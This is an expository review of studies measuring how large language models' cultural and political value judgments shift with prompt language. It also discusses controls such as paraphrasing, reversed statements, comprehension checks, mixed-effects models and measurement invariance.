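Models make countries look too similar even when they are asked to predict people's answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate each society's average rating. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. The models also had trouble telling which societies were stricter, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33.

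These prompts were in English but always named the society. For 16 societies and 30 of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, the researchers repeated the test in the language of the original survey. The correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' answers recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. For example, a model that had shown half of the real variation in English would show between about 60% and 85% of it in the survey language.

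Estimates that vary more aren't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model gives lower ratings to every society when the prompt is in Japanese. If the evaluator asks about each society only in its own language, Japan will look stricter than it did in English and the estimates will vary more, even though the model used no extra knowledge of Japan. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about four societies in each of four languages. The extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

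Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided another check, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Writing a prompt in Arabic doesn't identify which of the two countries it is about. But even when the prompt named the country, none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in English or in Arabic.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked for advice instead of ratings. He gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other language models rated each reply from 1 (collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (individualist). The cleanest comparison keeps a sentence such as "I am from India" in the prompt and changes only the language:

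| Model | Change in rating from English to the native language | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.14 (more collectivist) | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.14 (more individualist) | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.09 (more individualist) | 0.097 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models react in three different ways: Claude becomes more collectivist, Gemini becomes more individualist, and GPT-5.4 responds only to the named country. The evidence that Gemini and GPT-5.4 differ is thin, because they moved in the same direction by similar amounts. After the usual correction for three comparisons, Claude's result is borderline and Gemini's is no longer significant. Still, the experiment suggests that a native-language prompt does not affect all models in the same way.

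He also found that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers from the same countries. The comparison is loose because it matches, for example, advice about an arranged marriage with a country's attitude to divorce, and because a 3 may not mean the same on both scales. His survey index also rates Japan (4.07) as more individualist than the United States (3.52), partly because it counts religious belief as collectivist and few Japanese people say religion is important to them.

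### Closer to the speakers, but not close

The best evidence that language moves answers towards the views of its speakers comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked eight models 144 questions from the World Values Survey and had each model give a percentage for each option. They chose ten countries where everyone had taken the survey in one language, so that the survey results reflected speakers of that language. Asking in that language instead of English brought the models' answers closer to the country's survey results in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The table shows Wasserstein scores for two of the countries.

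| Model and country | English | Local language | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models, China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Average of eight models, Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4, China | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4, Germany | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| GPT-5, China | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
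| GPT-5, Germany | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

On average, the local language helped about as much as naming the country, and the two together helped more than either alone. This contradicts Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, who found no benefit from combining them. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included GPT-4. The answer format might explain it, since Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had the models pick a single number. GPT-5's results agree with theirs, because the language added almost nothing once the prompt named the country.

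The gains are also small. On a question with four options, an increase from 0.812 to 0.837 amounts to moving about 7 answers in 100 by one step. Switching to Chinese or German closed only about an eighth of the gap between the models' average score and a perfect match.

Some of the gain may come from wording rather than culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that "having casual sex" in the English survey becomes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships in the German version, and sex outside marriage in the Arabic one. Egyptians answered the Arabic version, so a model given that version instead of the milder English one could move closer to their answers even if it knew nothing about Egypt. A further check would be whether German prompts bring a model's answers closer to those of Germans in particular. If they only make the model spread its answers more evenly,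 the scores could rise for many countries at once.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o mini survey questions about whether various acts can be justified, in the languages used for the survey in each country. The answers varied a good deal by language, but they matched people's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western countries and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the answers clustered around Western values, and in nearly every language the model rated bribery and cheating on taxes as less justifiable than people did. But on political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

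A model that is better at a language doesn't always match its speakers' values more closely. Rystrøm and colleagues asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, and had another model sort the imagined replies into "for" and "against". Google's Gemma models matched the speakers' values more closely when they had better language skills, but OpenAI's models did not show this pattern outside English.

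A better predictor was whether a model gave similar answers when asked about the same topic again. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because unreliable answers can't correlate strongly with anything. If *r*ₘ is the correlation between a model's repeated answers and *r*ₕ the same figure for people, then even a model with exactly the right underlying views should reach only about

highest expected correlation = √(*r*ₘ × *r*ₕ)

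Repeated samples of the survey respondents correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. If that figure is 0.75 for the people and a hypothetical 0.40 for the model, the highest correlation to expect between the model and the people is 0.55. A newer model could therefore seem closer to Danish values just because its answers were more consistent.

### Why the answers change

Changing only the prompt is an experiment, so an evaluator who gets different answers can safely conclude that the change caused the difference. But the evaluator can't tell from this experiment what in the model's training made it react that way. That would require training versions of a model differently, which outsiders can't do with the main commercial models. Most evidence about the role of training is therefore correlational.

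The amount of training text is one possible cause. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o answer 94 survey questions as citizens of different countries, in the local language, using 21 country-language pairs. The languages' share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's error rate and 44% in GPT-4o's. This is only a correlation, and countries whose languages have little web text differ from the United States and Germany in many other ways.

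The scoring may also exaggerate the pattern. Kazemi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the human average by at least half of that average. If people average 2 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 is wrong, but if they average 8, an answer of 5 is acceptable. On questions where 1 means that an act is never justifiable, this rule allows smaller errors for countries with strict views, which may also be countries with little web text. The researchers also left out Mandarin Chinese, which had an unusually high error rate despite its many speakers.

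The content of the training text may matter as much as the amount. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether government control of the media affects models' answers. In one experiment, they trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on further Chinese text. One copy got news articles scripted by the Chinese government, another got other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and a third got ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy standard training in English to act as an assistant.

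All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. This is good evidence that the content of training text can change answers in one language more than in others, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models, which learn from far more varied text.

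Those models have probably seen such articles. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open training collection shared long passages with state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents mentioning certain leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copies. State media may make up a larger share of the available text in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the figure at 17.8% for web text in Uyghur.

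Commercial models behave as this explanation predicts. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had research assistants compare them without knowing which language each prompt had been in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. The prompt language therefore changed the answers, but the evidence for attributing this to state media comes from the Llama experiment and the contents of the open training collection.

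The evidence from other countries is only correlational. The researchers studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more its language tended to shift answers in its government's favour, compared with English. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, repeated the analysis with newer models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and some governments may really be popular, so press freedom may not be the cause.

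The study compares a model's answers across languages but does not compare them with public opinion. Its explanation of the differences implies that a model's Chinese answers could move closer to the Chinese government's position without moving closer to what Chinese people think. A model learns from the text available in a language, so an organisation that publishes a great deal of it can have far more influence than the average speaker.

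Another proposed cause is the safety training and other feedback that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, most of which is in English. This might give a model American or Western European values in every language, or it might affect its English answers more than the rest. There is little direct evidence for either. Durmus and colleagues compared models with different amounts of training on human feedback, most of it from North Americans, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. That result counts against a large effect, but it comes from one family of models from 2023. A direct test would be to give copies of one model the same safety training in different languages and ask them the same questions about values.

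Finally, a model may use the language as a clue to the user's country. In the ordinary-advice experiment in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, the researchers translated all the answers into English, and another language model could usually still identify the culture associated with the prompt language. In a second test, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on questions about different countries' customs changed significantly with the prompt language. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered its scores, but the choice of string made no significant difference, so the effect of language was probably more than a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

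If the language were only a hint about the country, it should stop mattering once the prompt names the country. GPT-5's answers about China and Germany fit this prediction, as do the results of Rigouts Terryn and Bulté. But in the study by Liu and colleagues, switching from English to Chinese raised GPT-4's score for China from 0.825 to 0.872 even though the prompt already named the country. The language must also have affected GPT-4's answers in another way, perhaps by changing the meaning of the questions or by bringing in opinions from Chinese text.

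## How can a difference in values be told from a misunderstood question or noise?

A model that misreads a knowledge question usually loses a mark, but if it misreads a value question, the evaluator records whichever option it picks as its opinion. Suppose a model takes the Hindi version of "Grown-up children should live near their elderly parents" as a claim about what most people do. It may answer "agree" because many families live that way, even though it rejects the advice in English, and the evaluator can't detect the misreading from the answer alone. Random variation or a small change of wording can also look like a change of opinion. No single test rules out all of these explanations, so an evaluator needs several controls.

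### Rewording the question in one language

Translating a question always changes its wording, so an evaluator first needs to know how much rewording changes the answers within one language. If rewording a question in English as "Adult children ought to live close to their ageing parents" changes the answers as much as translating it into Hindi does, the change in Hindi is weak evidence of a different opinion.

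Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, made an early comparison of this kind by measuring how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases and across translations, using the same scale for both. They used about 8,000 versions of questions on 180 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models were fairly consistent across both paraphrases and translations. Across English paraphrases, they were at least as consistent as the 81 people who took the same test.

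GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and the translations. Bilingual annotators checked the paraphrases in the other three languages and judged that the questions had the same meaning throughout in only 69% of the sets. Paraphrases that change the meaning make the baseline too high, which can hide a real effect of language.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a later comparison, is less reassuring. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire whose economic score runs from about −10 (left) to 10 (right). They then reworded the English, Spanish and French versions by machine-translating each into German and back. The table shows differences in the economic score.

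| Model | Spanish − English, official | Spanish − English, reworded | Spanish − French, official | Spanish − French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

With the official wording, GPT-3.5 looked more right-wing in Spanish than in English. Rewording removed that difference and made three other models look more left-wing in Spanish. But the differences between Spanish and French changed by less than a point, so most of the change probably came from the English version. In English alone, rewording moved four of the models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right. An evaluator who treated the English score as a fixed reference would have blamed Spanish for a change in the English answers. (The researchers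 collected the reworded answers in separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause.)

The researchers ran every questionnaire four times, and GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points was more than twice its standard deviation across runs. The shift was therefore unlikely to be random variation between runs, but it disappeared when the wording changed. Repeating the same questions would not have revealed that the shift depended on wording.

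Repetition can also make a result look more certain than it is. Didenko and colleagues explain why the question should be the unit of analysis rather than the single answer. If an evaluator collects *n* answers to each question and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the number of answers overstates the evidence by a factor of

1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Suppose an evaluator asks 40 questions 100 times each, and the correlation between repeated answers to the same question, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 4,000 answers carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. After a few repetitions, the evaluator learns more by adding questions and wordings than by repeating the same ones.

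### Independent translations and back-translation

A second translation can show whether a result depends on the first translator's choices. In the Political Compass study, 13 differences between languages were robust to the choice of statements, and 12 of them remained when machine translations replaced the official ones. Some of this stability is to be expected, because both sets of translations were compared with the same English questionnaire, the version whose results changed most when it was reworded. Two translators can also make the same questionable choice, such as using a word for "should" that sounds like an order.

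In back-translation, someone who hasn't seen the original translates the Hindi version into English, and the evaluator compares the two English texts. This catches large errors, and would have exposed the one in the Danish science question that had "time" in place of "distance". Back-translation is less likely to catch small shifts in meaning, since the German "sollen" and "sollten" can both be translated as "should". A good translator may also repair a clumsy sentence without noticing, which makes the Hindi text look better than it is.

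Bilingual readers can catch some of what back-translation misses. Before looking at any answers, the Political Compass researchers checked all 62 Spanish statements for changes in meaning and flagged ten, or 16%. These ten contributed 17% of the total difference between English and Spanish answers on the economic score and 22% on the social score. Leaving them out didn't reverse any of the robust Spanish–English differences. So the flagged statements seem to have mattered only a little more than the others.

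### Questions with a correct answer about the same statement

A model that is weak in a language may misunderstand a question even if the translation is perfect. An evaluator can test for this with a comprehension question, which has a correct answer. After the statement about elderly parents, for example, the model might read: "Ravi agrees with this statement. His sister plans to move far away from their parents for good. Would Ravi approve?" A model that took the statement as a description of what families usually do might answer that it can't tell. The evaluator should ask this in a separate conversation, so that it doesn't influence the model's answer to the opinion question. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting one question with four options right, but only a 1.6% chance of getting three right.

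Studies of models' values seem to use this control rarely, and a model's accuracy at judging values is a poor substitute for it. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had ten leading models judge whether replies to questions about public issues expressed acceptable values, in 14 languages. Native speakers had labelled the replies. When GPT-5.2 received only a definition of the task, it was 83.1% accurate in Spanish and 56.7% accurate in Chinese.

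The 26-point gap looks like poor comprehension of Chinese, but it can't be read as an effect of language alone. When the prompt included a detailed checklist, GPT-5.2 scored 79.1% in Chinese, its best result in any language, and only 68.3% in Spanish. A checklist doesn't teach a model Chinese, but this one made GPT-5.2 much stricter, so that it caught 95% of the unacceptable replies and passed only 37% of the acceptable ones. Its accuracy in a language therefore depends partly on what share of the replies in that language are acceptable. The replies also came from different sources in each language, so they aren't parallel items.

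Comprehension questions about the statements themselves avoid most of these problems, but a model can know who should live near whom and still read "should" as stronger in Hindi than in English. The statements it understands may also be the simplest ones, where its answers are steadier anyway. To check for this, the evaluator can paraphrase all the statements in English and compare how much the model's answers change. If they change more for the statements it misunderstood in Hindi, misunderstanding is not the whole explanation.

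### Reversed statements

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, and a model may do so more in one language than in another. Evaluators can detect this by adding reversed versions of the statements. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) used both negations and opposites. For "The state should lower taxes", the negation is "The state should not lower taxes" and an opposite is "The state should raise taxes". Negations test consistency more strictly, because someone who wants taxes to stay the same can reject both "lower" and "raise". But a model that overlooks the word "not" will seem to contradict itself.

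In a hypothetical questionnaire, half the statements favour family duty and half oppose it. The evaluator scores every answer so that a higher number means more support for family duty. Suppose the score is 0.7 points higher in Hindi than in English on the favourable statements, and 0.1 higher on the opposing ones. A stronger habit of agreeing raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, so the average of the two, 0.4, is the change in support, and half their difference, 0.3, is the change in the habit.

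Models' agreeing habits do seem to vary, though the evidence is difficult to read. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models in English, German and Polish, and concluded that in English they lean towards "no" whatever "no" means. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had rejected the same claim in a neutral question. That works for "Do you agree?", but answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the claim. A fairer test is to combine the two questions. A model without a habit should say "no" to exactly one of them, or 50% of the time overall. These shares come from Braun's published counts:

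| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 33% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 36% | 42% | 47% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40% | 57% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 52% | 36% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes" in English. GPT-4o has no lean in English or German but a clear one in Polish. The legal texts differed between languages, which may explain some of the variation. Some models may also have had trouble with the word "disagree".

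In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) gave 15 models 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They checked whether each opinion stayed the same across repeated samples, three paraphrases, a negated statement, a statement of the opposite view, a different answer order and six different instructions. Only six models passed more than half of these tests on average. Those six showed no significant overall difference between English and any other language, although their answers favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian. There were many more differences between models than between languages.

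Matching answers across languages could still be a coincidence, so the researchers used only English text to train two of the models towards left-wing or right-wing views. The models' opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. This is good evidence that the opinions were linked across languages, at least in small models and closely related languages.

Reversing a statement doesn't reveal a habit of choosing the middle option, because a neutral answer stays neutral. In *Large Means Left* (2025), models gave far fewer neutral answers to political statements in English than to the same statements in German. An evaluator who scores only the average could mistake this for stronger opinions in English. Reporting the share of neutral answers separately helps, as does repeating the questions without a middle option.

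### How large is a large shift?

A shift that survives all these controls may still be too small to matter. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), an early version of the Political Compass study, compared each model's shift between languages with the differences between models. It averaged scores over a neutral prompt and five Argentine political identities. GPT-3.5 scored 1.05 points further right in Spanish than in English, which was only 5.7% of the range of scores in the study but 88% of the average distance between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in English. GPT-5.2's shift on the social score was 81% of the average distance between the models, while GPT-4o's shift on the economic score was only 24%.

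Comparing a model's shift with the average distance between models is useful because people often use these scores to say that one model is more left-wing than another. That claim is weak if changing the language moves a model about as far as the typical gap between models. But the percentage depends heavily on which models are compared. According to the study's averages, GPT-5.2's social shift falls from 81% to 47% of the average distance when Qwen and Mistral replace the two older OpenAI models. In the later study, which used only a neutral prompt, the three OpenAI models had nearly identical economic scores in English, so GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points would be about 50 times the average distance between them.

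An evaluator should therefore also report the shift in points and name the models in the comparison. A distance between human populations, such as the one between Germany and Iran that Libovický used, is a more stable basis for comparison because it doesn't change when a company releases a new model.

Another way to judge a shift is to see whether it changes the order of the models. In the later Political Compass study, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed places when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of those pairs were so close that a tiny shift could reverse them. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian and found that the order mostly stayed the same. So a test can rank models similarly in two languages even when the scores in those languages aren't directly comparable.

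### From a shift of 0.8 to a claim

In an invented example, a model answers 40 statements about family duty on a five-point scale, half of them reversed. Its average support is 3.0 in English and 3.8 in Hindi, a shift of 0.8 points. Rewording the questionnaire within either language typically moves the average by 0.3 points. The shift is only 0.4 points on the 20 statements for which the model passes the comprehension questions in both languages, so it must be 1.2 points on the other 20.

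It is tempting to subtract the 0.3 from the shift and call the rest a difference in values. But rewording can push the average up or down, so the 0.3 is better treated as a margin of error. If there is one version of the questionnaire in each language, wording alone makes the two averages differ by about 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 points. The shift of 0.4 on the understood statements could then easily come from the wording. If the evaluator averages over ten versions in each language, the margin shrinks to 0.42 / √10 = 0.13, and 0.4 is three times as large. (This assumes that rewording moves the 20 understood statements about as much as all 40.)

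With ten versions, the evaluator can claim that the model expresses about 0.4 points more support for family duty in Hindi than in English on the statements it was shown to understand, and that neither rewording nor a habit of agreeing explains the difference. The larger shift on the other statements may come from misreading, a real difference in opinion, or both. The result also doesn't show whether the model learned this difference from Hindi text or guessed that the user was Indian.

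### The mixed-effects model

Instead of making these comparisons one at a time, an evaluator can estimate them together with a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that combines average effects with random differences between statements, wordings and so on. For each answer *y*, scored so that higher means more support:

*y* = α + β*H* + γ*F* + δ*HF* + κ*D* + λ*HD* + *s* + *tH* + *w* + *e*

*H* is 1 for Hindi and 0 for English. *F* is 1 if the model failed the comprehension questions about the statement and 0 if it passed. *D* is 1 for an original statement and −1 for a reversed one. α is the average support in English on the statements the model understood, γ is the difference in English on the statements it failed, and κ is its habit of agreeing in English. The other terms are:

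| Term | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β | Shift in Hindi on understood statements | 0.4 |
| δ | Extra shift on statements the model failed to understand | 0.8 |
| λ | Change in the habit of agreeing | 0.3 |
| *s* | How far support on one statement differs from the average | |
| *t* | How far the shift on one statement differs from the average shift | |
| *w* | Effect of one version of the questionnaire | Standard deviation 0.3 |
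| *e* | Remaining variation between runs | |

The value of λ comes from the reversed-statement example. For *s*, *t*, *w* and *e*, the evaluator mainly wants to know the spread. Including *t* prevents 100 answers to one statement from counting as 100 independent pieces of evidence about Hindi. If the order of the options also varies, it needs its own term.

With several models in the data, the evaluator can add *m* + *nH*, where *m* is a model's usual difference from the others in English and *n* is how far its shift in Hindi differs from the average shift. The evaluator can then compare the size of a model's shift, β + *n*, with the spread of *m*, which is the same kind of comparison that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used. Each model's shift should be estimated separately because an average can hide differences between models. *DEPART* (2026), which applied a similar method to scored tasks,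 found that the number of tokens per word had no clear average effect on reasoning scores, but differences between models in this effect accounted for 12.1% of all the variation.

The estimates describe the recorded scores, which also depend on how the evaluator collected and scored the answers. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) notes that an automatic scorer may give similar texts different scores in different languages. The regression estimates would include that difference as an effect of language.

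It also treats the step from "disagree" to "neither" as equal to the step from "agree" to "agree strongly". An ordered probit model avoids this by assuming a hidden continuous scale with cut-off points between the options:

Pr(answer is option *k* or lower) = Φ(τₖ − η)

Here η is the right-hand side of the regression without *e*, τₖ is the cut-off above option *k*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability.

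None of this works with a single statement. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) describes a survey in several countries in which Indonesians gave higher answers than others to one question about happiness. They may be happier, or they may tend to choose higher answers on such questions, and one question can't separate the two. Similarly, a single unreversed statement shows only the sum of β and λ, so a model that supports family duty more in Hindi looks the same as one that just agrees more often in Hindi.

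## Are these tests valid measures of a model's values?

Suppose a model's score for family duty is 0.4 points higher in Hindi than in English, and neither wording nor misreading explains the difference. The model may still not value family duty more in Hindi, because the same level of support might produce a higher number on the Hindi scale. The score might also be unrelated to the advice the model gives a user who has to choose between taking a job abroad and staying with an ageing mother.

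### What a comparison of scores requires

Questionnaire designers assume that a trait they can't observe, such as support for family duty, influences answers that they can. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the relationship as

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

Here *Xᵢ* is the answer to statement *i*, *ξ* is the level of the trait and *εᵢ* is noise. The loading *λᵢ* is how far the answer moves when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept *αᵢ* is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Measurement invariance holds if two test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, regardless of their group or the language they answer in.

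Researchers usually test this in steps. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) defines the first three levels in the table, and *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, a psychiatric study, adds the last.

| Level | What has to be the same in both languages | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements reflect the trait | No scores yet |
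| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait goes with other traits |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | The spread of scores |

A claim that a model scores higher in Hindi than in English compares averages, so it needs scalar invariance. Suppose a model with support level *ξ* for a statement scores 1.0 + 0.8*ξ* in English and 1.6 + 0.8*ξ* in Hindi, because the Hindi wording is milder and easier to accept. A model with a support level of 2.5 then scores 3.0 in English and 3.6 in Hindi, although its support is the same. Because the loadings are equal, an evaluator can still compare the gap between two models across languages. A second model with a support level of 3.5 scores 0.8 points more than the first in both.

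A different intercept on a single statement is differential item functioning (DIF), and comparing that statement with the others can reveal it. If Hindi raises the answers to every statement by the same amount, the result looks just like stronger support unless some statements are reverse-worded.

Even surveys of people often fail these tests. Zercher and colleagues examined three statements about universalism, such as the importance of treating everyone in the world equally, in 15 European countries over six survey rounds. The exact test justified comparing averages for only 37 of the 90 combinations of country and round. A newer test, which allows small differences in loadings and intercepts, justified it for 73. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), Alemán and Woods found in 2016 that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack even metric invariance outside advanced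 post-industrial democracies. Welzel, who created one of the best-known indices from that survey, rejects strict versions of the invariance requirement, as Didenko and colleagues note.

The dispute affects research on models because many studies use these surveys to measure models' values. Comparing a model's Hindi answers with its English ones requires the questionnaire to measure the same values in the same way in both languages. Comparing its Hindi answers with those of Indians also requires the questionnaire to work the same way for models as for people.

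### The objection to human questionnaires

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests until someone shows that the tests work on models. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions on a particular group of people, and the scores have their usual meaning only for that group.

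They also point out that a model can easily score like a human. Average human scores on a five-point personality scale lie near the middle, between about 2.9 and 3.7 in one sample. A program that gave the same answer to every statement would also score near the middle, because half the statements are reverse-scored. An average close to the human one is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a human-like trait.

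In one example, GPT-4 took a personality test 100 times. The test included the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among people, this statement has a standardised loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means that open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in their answers (0.60²). Across GPT-4's runs, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variation.

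This comparison is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between runs of one model. If one person took the test 100 times in a day, open-mindedness would also explain little of the variation in their answers, because it would hardly change between sittings. A model with perfectly steady traits would therefore fail this validity check completely. GPT-4 gave the same answer to 18 of the 60 statements every time, and the researchers had to leave those out.

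Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agree with ordinary statements tend to disagree with reversed ones, which express the opposite view, so their average answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Response habits accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people. A questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements can cancel a habit of agreeing, but only a small part of the variation is left for measuring values.

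One reply is that a model's answers are behaviour, which people may want to record even if no stable trait lies behind it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* takes this position. It says that it is not a full test of invariance and does not claim to have found a model's true politics. It examines whether a company's Spanish-speaking users get the same political treatment as its English-speaking ones. Users who read only one language can't compare the answers, so they can't complain about a difference or switch products because of it.

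A sceptic might answer that such a record describes only how the model fills in that questionnaire. Few users ask a model to grade 62 political statements, so the answers matter to most users only if they predict what the model does in ordinary conversations. It is also risky to generalise from one questionnaire, because Barmettler found that a model's political leaning depends on which questionnaire is used.

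### Do the answers predict conduct?

Song, Choi and colleagues tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). They took 104 real requests from chat logs and advice columns, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had established which values people associate with each reply. The team made two rankings of ten values for each model, one from its answers to a questionnaire and one from the probability it gave to the replies that express each value.

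Two versions of the questionnaire produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities was only about 0.3, and ranged from 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B to −0.08 for Qwen3-30B on the longer questionnaire. Among people, the questionnaire did help predict which replies they identified with.

A likely reason is that models recognise what a questionnaire is about. When Song and colleagues asked models which value or trait an item measures, the models did well on the questionnaire statements and very badly on the realistic replies. Song and colleagues then disguised the personality statements, turning "is talkative" into a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The intended trait then explained 24% of the variation in the answers, down from 49%. So part of a model's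 consistency on these tests probably comes from recognising the topic and giving the agreeable answer.

The rankings based on reply probabilities may themselves be unreliable, because replies that express the same value got scores almost as scattered as those of randomly grouped replies. If the rankings' reliability were only 0.2, the highest correlation to expect with a questionnaire of reliability 0.74 would be √(0.74 × 0.2), or about 0.38, which is close to the observed 0.3. A correlation this low could mean that the models have no stable values or that this method is too noisy to detect them.

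*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used actual tasks instead of probabilities and also found little agreement between test scores and behavior. Scores for sexism, racism and morality had weak or negative correlations with what models did in related tasks. Some of the models that behaved worst got the least sexist or racist scores, so an evaluator who relied on the tests would have picked the wrong models.

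### Survey questions and requests for advice

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, presented 55 topics from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, both as survey questions and as requests for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son had just come out. Another run of Claude rated the view implied by each reply on the survey's scale.

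In the survey format, Claude's answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages on 31 of 47 questions. It rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Any person who answers 10 is also above every national average, so this result is less extreme than it sounds.

The advice was less blunt, with about 61% of the replies presenting several views and leaning towards one, and 30% giving a clear recommendation. Pourdavood reports that the same values appeared in both formats but doesn't give a figure for how closely the answers matched, which an evaluator would most want to know.

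When survey questions came without an instruction to complete a survey, Claude declined 44% of them, often saying it had no personal beliefs. It declined none of the requests for advice. A refusal on a questionnaire is therefore a poor sign that a model will refuse to give users guidance on the same subject.

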